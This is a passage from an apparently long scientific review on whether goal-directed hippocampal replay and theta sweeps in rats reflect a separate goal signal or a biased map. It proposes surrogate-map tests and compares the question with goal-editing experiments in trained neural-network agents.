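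Basu and colleagues also disturbed this activity by stimulating the neurons with light for six seconds. The rats made more errors when stimulation began as they set off than when it began as they started to lick a well. Their performance had largely recovered by the next trial, so they had not forgotten which wells were rewarded.

The orbitofrontal signal therefore specifies the current target and influences where the rat goes. Basu and colleagues did not record hippocampal sequences at the same time, so it is unknown whether the signal steers replay. The influence might run the other way, as Pfeiffer suggests, with ripples containing the goal activating orbitofrontal neurons that then maintain the goal during the run. This can't be essential on the ten-well track, because rats perform well there without a hippocampus, but it could happen in the open field.

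Prefrontal regions may also be necessary when an animal has to predict a goal that has not yet appeared. In *The medial prefrontal cortex is required for prospective navigation*, Lee, Cho and Jo (2026) moved the hidden platform in a water maze by a constant angle on every trial of a day, so a preference for previously rewarded places would lead an animal to the wrong spot. They conclude from lesions that the task requires the medial prefrontal cortex. This is evidence that the region contributes to prospective behaviour, but not that it directs replay.

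### A maze where the rat can't walk straight to the goal

On a straight track, the goal usually lies in the direction the rat has been running. The Honeycomb maze separates these two directions. It is 2 metres across and has 61 hexagonal platforms that experimenters can raise and lower. Before each choice, the rat waits on one raised platform for about ten seconds, until two neighbouring platforms rise, at least one of them closer to the goal. Rats tend to turn around while they wait, so their head direction, their movement direction and the direction of the goal all differ.

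Yu and colleagues analysed recordings from Ormond and O'Keefe (2022), *Hippocampal place cells have goal-oriented vector fields during navigation*. The combined rate maps of the place cells did not over-represent the goal, and the rats' movements were not concentrated in its direction. Yet the 537 replays tended to point toward the goal. The direction of replay therefore probably did not come from extra place cells at the goal or from copying straight runs to it.

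It does not rule out links that favour the goal. Rats move in many directions on each platform, but their steps between platforms must bring them closer to the goal overall. If a rat starts six platforms away and arrives in ten moves, each taking it one platform closer or farther, eight of those moves must have brought it closer. A successor representation built from these steps would favour the goal even though the rat's moment-to-moment movements did not.

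The shape of the maze may also contribute. A rat 50 cm or more from a central goal, as in these replays, is likely to be near the edge, and long paths from the edge have to lead inwards. The cosine of the angle between two directions measures how well they agree. It is 1 when they are the same and 0 when they are at right angles. In a round maze 2 metres across, with the goal at the centre, replays that began 50 cm from the goal and ended at random places would have an average cosine of 0.48 with the goal direction. For replays that began at the very edge, the average would be 0.85.

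The effect would be smaller if the goal were off-centre or the replays were short. Yu and colleagues compared replay direction with shuffled data and with head direction, but a comparison with unrewarded platforms would address the problem more directly. The open-field study is stronger here because it compared HOME with the other wells.

In a separate experiment, researchers moved the goal on the Honeycomb maze. Four of the five rats learned the new location, while the fifth kept returning to the old one. In those four, theta sweeps pointed more towards the new goal than the old one, which the shape of the maze can't easily explain. However, the comparison used trials after the rats had learned the change, so their maps had time to adapt. It also concerned sweeps, not replay.

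### A network with an input for goal direction

To explain the sweeps, Yu and colleagues extended the network from *A systems model of alternating theta sweeps via firing rate adaptation* (2025). One part of their network is a ring of cells that each prefer a different compass direction. The activity hᵢ of direction cell i follows

τ dhᵢ/dt = −hᵢ + Σⱼ Jᵢⱼ f(hⱼ) − aᵢ + Mᵢ + Gᵢ.

The time constant τ sets how quickly the activity changes. The weights Jᵢⱼ make cells with similar preferred directions excite one another, and the function f includes inhibition that keeps the activity in one part of the ring. The term aᵢ is fatigue, which grows while the cell is active, and Mᵢ is an input for the rat's own direction, which varies with the theta rhythm. Yu and colleagues added the final term, an input for the direction of the goal:

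Gᵢ = A × exp(−(ψᵢ − φ)² / 4γ²).

Here ψᵢ is the cell's preferred direction, φ is the direction of the goal, A is the strength of the input and γ sets its width. The active direction cells then drive a sweep of activity across a sheet of place cells, starting from the rat's location. If A is zero, the sweeps alternate between left and right because each one fatigues the cells that produced it. A strong enough goal input overrides this alternation.

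The model also predicts a reversal in the timing of single cells. When a rat moves towards the goal, sweeps run forwards, so a cell fires late in the theta cycle while its field is still ahead and earlier once the rat has passed the field. When the rat moves away from the goal, sweeps run backwards, and the order should reverse. Yu and colleagues found this reversal when they pooled all the recorded place cells, though the correlations between firing time and distance were tiny (−0.026 towards the goal and 0.007 away from it).

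These results show that a goal signal would be enough to produce the sweeps, but not that the brain contains one, because the modellers supply φ themselves. Yu and colleagues name the retrosplenial cortex and the medial prefrontal cortex as possible sources of such a signal. The added input specifies only a direction, so it could explain why a path heads for the goal but not why it stops there.

The network does not simulate replay, so it does not test the idea from Yu and colleagues that sweeps strengthen the links that replay later follows. Sweeps are frequent enough to make the idea plausible. The recordings on the Honeycomb maze contained 137,651 sweeps in 118 trials, or about 1,170 per trial, but only a limited number of moves between platforms. If each sweep changed the connections even slightly, the combined effect could be larger than that of the rat's actual route.

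The order of events in the open field also partly fits this account. Pfeiffer found that theta sweeps became faster during the first trials and levelled off at about the time smooth replays to HOME began to appear. But the account requires sweeps that point to the goal, and Pfeiffer did not find them.

### Do theta sweeps point to the goal?

In the open-field recordings, Pfeiffer found that sweeps near HOME followed the rat's movement much more closely than the direction of HOME. Yu and colleagues analyzed the same recordings and found that, on returns to HOME, sweeps followed the goal direction more closely than the movement. The two analyses used very different selection criteria.

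| | Pfeiffer | Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from HOME | Within 25 cm | Any |
| Movement | More than 30° away from the direction of HOME | Any direction |
| Speed | Over 10 cm per second | Over 5 cm per second |
| Part of the session | Trials 8 to 11, with returns and searches together | Whole session, with returns and searches separate |
| Theta cycles | 1,162 | About 85,000 |
| Measure | Speed of the decoded position along each direction, averaged over cycles | Direction of the longest outward stretch in each cycle |

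Pfeiffer had good reason to look close to HOME, since the average sweep in that analysis was less than 8 cm long and could only reach a nearby goal. But a sweep can point to a distant goal without reaching it. On the Honeycomb maze, sweeps were more concentrated around the goal direction when the rat was further from the goal. Small errors in where a sweep aims also change its direction more at short range. A sweep aimed at a point 10 cm to one side of the goal is off by 27 degrees from 20 cm away, but by only 6 degrees from a metre away.

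The limit on movement direction may have been more important. Pfeiffer intended it to exclude rats moving away from HOME, but it only required the angle between the movement and the goal to be less than 180 degrees, and a rat is moving away at any angle over 90 degrees. The sample could therefore include many cycles from rats that had just drunk at HOME and were leaving to search for a RANDOM well. HOME was no longer their target, so we would not expect a goal signal to make their sweeps point to it.

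Separating returns from searches supports this explanation. In the statistical model from Yu and colleagues, the average cosine between sweeps and the goal direction was about 0.07 during searches and 0.16 during returns. The average cosine between sweeps and the direction of movement was about 0.07 during searches and 0.05 during returns. Combining searches and returns would therefore make the goal effect look weaker than it is during returns.

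The effect is also weak in individual sweeps. If some sweeps pointed exactly at the goal and the rest pointed in random directions, a cosine of 0.16 would mean that only about one in six pointed at the goal. Decoding errors probably hide some of the real alignment, but most sweeps on the way to HOME can't be read as clearly pointing to it.

Differences in sampling do not explain everything. Pfeiffer saw clear forward movement along the rat's path, whereas Yu and colleagues found almost no alignment with movement during returns. The two studies probably disagree because they extracted the sweeps differently. Applying both methods to the same theta cycles would show whether this is the cause. For now, the goal effect has more support, because Yu and colleagues also found it on the Honeycomb maze, where movement and goal direction are easier to separate.

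Tang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-directed hippocampal theta sweeps during memory-guided navigation*, found both kinds of sweep in another group of rats. Some sweeps alternated regularly between left and right. Others, which appeared with learning, led towards remembered goals and predicted the rat's path. Such a mixture would also explain why the average alignment in the open field was so low.

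The two groups disagree about the mechanism. Tang and colleagues propose that a subset of CA1 cells encodes the direction of the goal relative to the rat, and that these cells generate the goal-directed sweeps when inhibition is reduced. Yu and colleagues found this tuning in about 23 per cent of their cells, but those cells fired no faster in goal-directed sweeps than in other sweeps. They concluded that the sweeps' direction comes from coordination across the whole population, and placed the goal input outside the hippocampus.

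### Goal, attention or fixed rhythm

A sweep towards a goal might also reflect what the rat is attending to. Vollan, Schellenberger and colleagues found that sweeps follow a moving target, even when the rat has never learned a goal location. The rats in this experiment chased food on a string, and when a rat lost track of the food, its sweeps turned towards the food before the rat did (Mesa, 2026, *New findings begin to resolve theta sweep debate*).

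An attention signal could still meet the definition of a goal signal when the animal attends to its target. But it would also respond to a sudden noise or an interesting object, and replay shaped by such sweeps might lead to places the rat does not intend to visit. Edvard Moser, one of the researchers, told Mesa that anything that momentarily demands attention could attract the sweeps.

The alternating sweeps may need neither a goal nor attention. *Decoding Medial Entorhinal Cortical Dynamics Produces Planning‐Like Alternations in Hippocampal theta Sequences* (2026) suggests that they could be a by-product of a fixed rhythm in the entorhinal cortex. On a T-shaped maze, sweeps that alternate left and right will look like planning because they point down each arm in turn. The paper proposes testing this on an F-shaped maze, where both options lie on the right. A fixed left-right rhythm could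 not explain sweeps that alternated between those two arms. If the sweeps did not alternate there, the brain might still use the rhythm for planning on mazes where the options do lie to the left and right.

Tang and colleagues provide the most direct link between sweeps and replay. They found that ripples preferentially replayed the goal-directed sweeps. We would expect this if sweeps during movement shaped the connections that replay later follows, but it could also happen if sweeps and replay both followed connections that already favoured the goal.

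## Tests that tell a goal signal from a biased map, in animals and in trained agents

Replay might end at the goal simply because connections in the map already favour it. To test this, an experimenter can build a model map with such connections but no goal signal, let it generate sequences, and count how many end at the goal. If real replays end there more often than the simulated ones, the model is missing something that affects where replay ends in the brain.

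### Generating sequences without a target

The map can come from the rat's own movements. If n(x, y) is the number of times the rat has moved from square x to a neighbouring square y, an estimate of the probability of that step is

T(y | x) = [n(x, y) + 1] / [n(x) + k],

where n(x) is the number of moves out of x and k is the number of neighbours. Adding 1 keeps a step possible even if the rat never took it. If a square has four neighbours and the rat left it ten times, six of them towards HOME, the estimate for that step is 7/14, or 0.5.

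The counts should include only movements from before the replay, because the replay may have influenced what the rat did next. They should also pool searches and returns. A map fitted to returns alone would already contain the target, because the rat was heading for HOME on every return.

Other maps are worth testing too. SFMA and the model in *A unifying account of replay as context-driven memory reactivation* can both generate surrogates in which reward strengthens memories. Experimenters should estimate the size of the reward effect from other sessions, because they could reproduce any preference by tuning it to the endpoints they are testing. Yu and colleagues suggest that theta sweeps shape later replay. If so, a map based on the animal's movements would lack some links and its surrogates would reach the goal too rarely, so it would be worth fitting another map to the sweeps.

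Each surrogate replay should start where a real replay started and last as long. Simulated cells with the recorded place fields then emit spikes along the surrogate's path, and the experimenter applies the same decoder and selection criteria used on the real replays. Decoding errors and extra place fields at the reward will affect the surrogates as much as the real replays.

If a share qᵢ of the surrogates for event i end at the goal, and K real events do, the excess in standard deviations is

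z = (K − Σqᵢ) / √(Σqᵢ(1 − qᵢ)).

With 300 events and an average qᵢ of 0.1, the map predicts 30 endpoints at the goal, with a standard deviation of about 5. A count of 48 would be 3.5 standard deviations too high. By contrast, an even spread over 36 wells predicts only eight endpoints, so an experimenter who used that baseline would see a large excess even in a count of 30, which the map fully explains. (The formula treats events as independent. Replays from the same pause may not be, so the real uncertainty is larger.)

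An excess rules out only the maps that the experimenter tried, and a match does not rule out a goal signal.

The method also needs checking on sequences whose origin is known. *Recurrent Spiking Networks Solve Planning Tasks* simulates rats planning a route to HOME in an open field, with ten neurons that represent the rat's current location and ten that fire steadily to represent the target. The test should find an excess in this network's sequences but none in replay after random foraging. Such replay resembles a random walk both in rats and in the model from *Online Preplay and Offline Replay Optimize Action Selection* (2026), where a simulated hippocampus guides an agent's movements.

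The closest existing comparison in rats is in *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior*, by Kristopher Jensen, Guillaume Hennequin and Marcelo Mattar. They reanalysed 37 sessions from the experiment with changing barriers and found that more replays passed through the Home well than through randomly chosen other locations. Comparing Home with random locations does not account for the rats' many rewarded runs to Home, whereas comparing the replays with surrogates from a fitted map would.

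### Changing the target or the history

A better experiment would change the target while keeping the rat's history equal. Two wells could give milk equally often, in random order, with a tone before each run to signal which one is full. After 20 rewards at each well, a biased map should produce equal numbers of replays ending at each. If a goal signal makes replays twice as likely to end at the signalled well as at the other, 60 replays should divide about 40 to 20, which is 2.6 standard deviations from an even split. The experimenter should sort the replays by the tone, not by where the rat went, because the rat may follow whichever path it has replayed.

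The tone could still act as a context label that selects one of two learned sets of links. To rule this out, the experimenter could put food at one well and water at the other, then let the rat fill up on one of them partway through a session. This would change what the rat wants without a learned cue and avoid the daily alternation that complicated the hunger and thirst experiment.

The opposite test keeps the target at HOME and changes the history of another well. If the links reflect the animal's habits, extra unrewarded runs to that well should attract replay to it. If reward strengthens memories, free milk there should have the same effect. This would also address the objection that HOME had given many more rewards than any other well. However, a rat may start to want a well that gives free milk, so the experimenter has to check that it still runs straight to HOME when free to choose.

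Place fields may gather at the other well too, but probably slowly. The goal's novelty may also matter, according to *Insensitivity of Place Cells to the Value of Spatial Goals*.

### Silencing a signal and writing in another

Silencing a goal signal should reduce the excess of replay endpoints at the target. If the map is also biased, some preference for the target will remain, and its size can be estimated from the surrogates.

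If silencing a region has no effect, the goal signal may be elsewhere. In *REMI* (2025), a network model of the hippocampus and entorhinal cortex, place cells recall the grid-cell pattern of the goal from sensory and motivational cues. A planning network then moves the grid-cell activity step by step towards that pattern. A goal the hippocampus recalls this way might survive the loss of an outside input such as the nucleus reuniens.

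The most direct test would be to impose a false target. An experimenter could record the activity in the orbitofrontal cortex that precedes runs to well B, then use light to reproduce it while the rat is preparing to run to well A. If that activity steers replay, more replay sequences should end at B. Stimulating an equal number of randomly chosen neurons should not have this effect, and neither should reproducing the activity for well A, the rat's existing target.

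The rat might still run to A even if the false target changes where replay ends. Nalluru and colleagues suggest that replay may train the brain's model for later use instead of determining the next choice, so the experimenter should measure both where replay ends and where the rat runs next.

The table gives the result that each mechanism predicts if it acts alone.

| Test | Extra cells at the reward | Links that lean towards the reward | Selection of rewarded memories | Separate goal signal | Done in animals? |
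|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare replay with surrogates from a map | Match if the surrogates use the recorded fields | Match if the map includes the leaning links | Match if reward strengthens memories in the map | More real endpoints at the target | Partly |
| Change the target, with equal visits and rewards | No change | No change | No change | Endpoints move to the new target | No |
| Add visits or rewards elsewhere, with the same target | Slow shift if new fields gather there | Shift after extra visits; reward may add to it | Shift after extra rewards; visits may add to it | No change | Partly |
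| Silence the candidate signal | No change | No change | No change | Endpoints fall to the level of the surrogates | Yes, with a small effect |
| Write in a false target | No change | No change | No change | Endpoints move to the false target | No |

The "yes" for the silencing test refers to the nucleus reuniens, although Golipour and colleagues did not count replay endpoints. They also changed the target on the ten-well track, but the rewards changed at the same time. Kleinman and Foster changed the reward at one end of a track but did not measure where replay ended. Basu and colleagues disturbed the orbitofrontal signal but did not replace it with the pattern for another well.

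### How a network can generate paths to a reward it doesn't represent

The artificial agents discussed here are neural networks that learn to act in an environment. Experimenters can read and change all of their activity and connections. Many agents include a world model, which predicts what will happen next.

Suppose a world model learns to predict an agent's next position from recordings of the agent's past runs. The agent has learned to find a reward and takes the correct branch at each of five junctions 95 per cent of the time. A model that reproduces these frequencies will generate a path to the reward 77 per cent of the time (0.95⁵), although it has never received a reward and stores no target. The bias comes from the agent's choices in the recordings. If the model instead predicts the result of each action, and the experimenter supplies random left or right turns, only 3 per cent of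 the paths will reach the reward (0.5⁵).

Krishna, Bredenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Sufficient conditions for offline reactivation in recurrent neural networks*, derive a similar result for networks that only track position. The networks receive signals about the animal's velocity and have to work out where it is, while random noise disturbs their activity. The best way to correct for the noise is to move the activity towards patterns that were common during training. When the velocity signals stop, the correction and the noise continue:

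Δr = σ² ∇log p(r) Δt + √2 σ η.

Here r is the network's activity, p(r) is how common each pattern was in training, and ∇log p(r) is the direction in which patterns become more common fastest. The noise η has variance Δt, and σ sets its strength. This process is called Langevin sampling, and in the long run it produces each pattern as often as it occurred in training.

We can apply the same equation to a single position x on a track. If positions in training follow a normal distribution around a reward at g, with standard deviation s, then ∇log p = (g − x)/s². The activity therefore drifts towards g, and it drifts faster when x is further from g. Here g is only the average of the agent's past positions, even though it looks like a target in the equation.

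Krishna and colleagues tested the prediction by making their simulated animal stay mostly in a ring around the centre of an arena. With no input, the network's decoded positions also concentrated in that ring, although the simulation had no reward. The theory explains how often each place appears, but not the order of the steps or where a short sequence ends. In a related network that tracked head direction, training with mostly counter-clockwise turns biased later activity in the same direction, but less clearly.

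In a follow-up, *Second-Order Dynamics in Noisy RNNs Produce Exploration and Temporal Compression in Replay*, Casco-Rodriguez, Krishna and Baraniuk (2026) trained networks on simulated runs through a T-maze and around a triangle. In each run, the animal went from a starting point to an endpoint and stayed there. Without input, the networks retraced these runs and stalled at the same endpoints. An animal that runs to a reward and stops to drink produces similar training data.

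They also changed the networks after training. Adding fatigue made sequences stop short of their endpoints or continue from one endpoint to another. Adding momentum, which carries over part of the previous change in activity, made sequences reach their endpoints in up to 30 per cent less time. The number of replays that end at a reward can therefore change even if the target and the training runs stay the same. Surrogates for rat replay need realistic fatigue and momentum, or the experimenter may mistake a difference in either for a goal signal.

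### A planning network compared with rats

The surrogate test can be more exact in an agent than in a rat, because the experimenter can train a second network on the same runs without giving it any information about the goal. The network from Jensen and colleagues would be a good candidate because it represents a goal. It moves through a maze of 16 squares, finds a hidden reward, and then has to return to it from random starting points. Every 20-second episode has a new maze and reward location. The network's connections are fixed after training, so it can remember the reward's location only through its ongoing activity.

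The agent can either move, which takes 400 milliseconds of simulated time, or imagine a path, which takes 120 milliseconds and is called a rollout. At the start of a rollout, the program reads out the network's best estimate of the goal and holds it fixed. The network then samples up to eight moves from its policy (the probabilities it assigns to each action) and predicts where each move leads. The rollout stops early if it reaches the estimated goal.

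In the sampling formula for replay, the imagined goal affects h, the probability of stopping. The policy generates the steps, and it depends on the goal through the network's activity. Editing only the imagined goal should therefore change where rollouts stop without steering them to the new location. To redirect the steps, an experimenter would have to change the network activity that drives the policy.

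The stopping rule also ends a rollout whenever it reaches the goal, which inflates the share of rollouts that end there. A fairer measure is how often rollouts reach the goal compared with other squares. By that measure, the goal was over-represented in the agent's rollouts, as Home was in rat replay.

Jensen and colleagues could also test whether rollouts influence behaviour. They sampled one rollout that reached the goal and one that did not, both from the same network state. The successful rollout made the agent more likely to take that rollout's first step, and the unsuccessful one made it less likely to take its first step. Rats were also more likely to take the first step of a replay if the replay reached Home without crossing a wall. But experimenters cannot put a rat back into the same state, so whatever made the rat replay a path to Home may also have made it go there.

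To avoid this problem, they looked at pauses in which a rat produced at least three replays before returning to Home. Home became more over-represented with each replay. The increase over the first replay was not quite significant for the second (P = 0.068) but was significant for the third (P = 0.009). The rat makes no visits and gets no new rewards between these replays, so a fixed map alone does not predict the increase. The analysis corrected for the effect of time, which makes recovery from fatigue a less likely explanation.

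The pattern could still be a selection effect. If rats tend to leave after a replay that reaches Home, then in a pause with three replays, the early ones usually failed to reach it. Jensen and colleagues consider this unlikely because the next reward became available only after a delay of 5 to 15 seconds, but they do not rule it out. The result suggests that something other than a fixed map affects replay, but it does not identify a goal signal.

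Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *A new theory of planning* (2025) describes a successor model by Jensen and other researchers. In *A mechanistic theory of planning in prefrontal cortex*, different neurons represent different future moments, so the network represents the whole path at once. Its connections contain the maze's layout, while a separate input specifies where and when reward will be available. When the researchers set this input to zero after a plan had formed, the activity spread out around the agent's current location. This is the result expected from the silencing test if a goal signal acts on an unbiased map. However, a reviewer objected that the reward input may already contain most of the plan, in which case the network would only be processing it.

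### Editing the target in a maze-solving network

Researchers have already put false targets into artificial agents. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) describes a network that had learned to find cheese in pictures of mazes. During training, the cheese was always in the top right corner region. In new mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, the network sometimes ignored it and went towards that corner. It reached the cheese in 71 per cent of about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner diverged.

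Halfway through the network, Mini and colleagues found 11 channels, or grids of activity, that tracked the cheese's location. They replaced the activity in these channels with activity from another maze. When the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, the network's preferred action at the point where the routes diverged changed in 40 per cent of cases, compared with 11 per cent when the cheese was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behaviour mainly through the cheese's location, though they also carry some other information.

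Changing one of the 32,768 activity values at this stage often sent the agent to the corresponding part of the maze. The agent was harder to steer towards targets far from the route to the top right corner. Mini and colleagues scored each edit by how probable it made the moves towards the target. The average score was 0.647 for an edit to one channel and 0.695 for edits to all 11. Moving the actual cheese worked better, so other parts of the network must also have tracked its position.

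A bias from training and a changeable signal can therefore affect the same agent. The network's preference for the corner persisted when the cheese was elsewhere, much as a biased map would favour an old reward site. The cheese signal could change at once without any change in the network's connections. But this signal may represent where the network sees cheese, whether or not it is heading there, since subtracting the signal often had the same effect as hiding the cheese. A maze with two visible objects, only one of which is the target, would help show whether the signal represents what the network sees or what it is pursuing.

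This network chooses moves without generating an imagined path, so it shows how to insert a target but provides no replay endpoints to count. Later studies found internal plans in agents that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers to predict from the agent's activity where it would later push boxes. These classifiers did much better than ones that used only the board. Bush and colleagues then edited the plans and got the agent to follow different ones.

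*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) shows how such a network builds its plans. Some of its connections encode how each push changes a box's position, which is part of a map. Activity spreads along these connections, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, so the targets on the current board determine where the backward paths begin.

### What an edit can miss or mimic

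A network can contain information about a target without using it. *STAGE* (2026) examined OpenVLA, a model that controls a robot from images and instructions. A classifier could identify the target from the model's activity. But when the researchers copied activity for a different target into one layer, the robot's action moved towards the one appropriate for that target in only 37 of 100 cases.

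An edit may also fail to change behaviour because it is too small. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) changed either the position of a language model agent or that of its goal. Copying the resulting activity into one layer at a time changed the agent's action in none of 456 attempts, but copying all the layers together always changed it. Testing only single layers could therefore have suggested that this activity had no influence, and silencing one brain region could mislead in the same way.

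Conversely, an edit can attract an agent without changing its target. In *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025), researchers altered a patch of the environment so that the agent's internal representation of it matched that of the goal. The agent often made a detour into the patch, even when it eventually reached the real goal. Similarly, an experimenter who changed a rat's place cells around well B could mistake the extra replays that end there for evidence of a new target.

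*Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) describes a method that helps distinguish a changed target from a changed map in language models by editing attention heads, the components that retrieve information from earlier text. Replacing a head's query changes what it searches for, which is like changing the target, while replacing its keys and values changes what it finds, which is more like changing the map.

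### Where the comparison with brains fails

Researchers can freeze a trained network's connections while they change its goal. A rat's connections keep changing, so a shift in its replay could come from the new goal or from the changed connections. Researchers can also read a network's rollout exactly, but they have to estimate a rat's replayed path from the spikes of a small sample of cells.

The planning network's designers built its rollouts to always begin at the agent's location and run forwards. Rat replay can also run backwards or begin elsewhere. A reverse replay that ends at a reward starts from a place the rat would reach after the reward, so its endpoint need not mean the same thing as the end of a planned route.

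The agent also needed eight million training episodes to learn how to use rollouts, far more experience than any rat gets. A network that plans with goal-directed sequences shows that such a mechanism would work, but not that the hippocampus uses it. Likewise, networks that generate paths to a reward without a target don't show that the hippocampus does the same.

These differences matter most for the experiment that researchers have yet to try in rats. A false target disappears from a network with frozen connections when the edit ends, but in a rat, each replay to the false target might strengthen the links towards it. Later replays could then end there without any goal signal. The first few replays after the stimulation begins would therefore be the most informative, because the map would have had little time to change.
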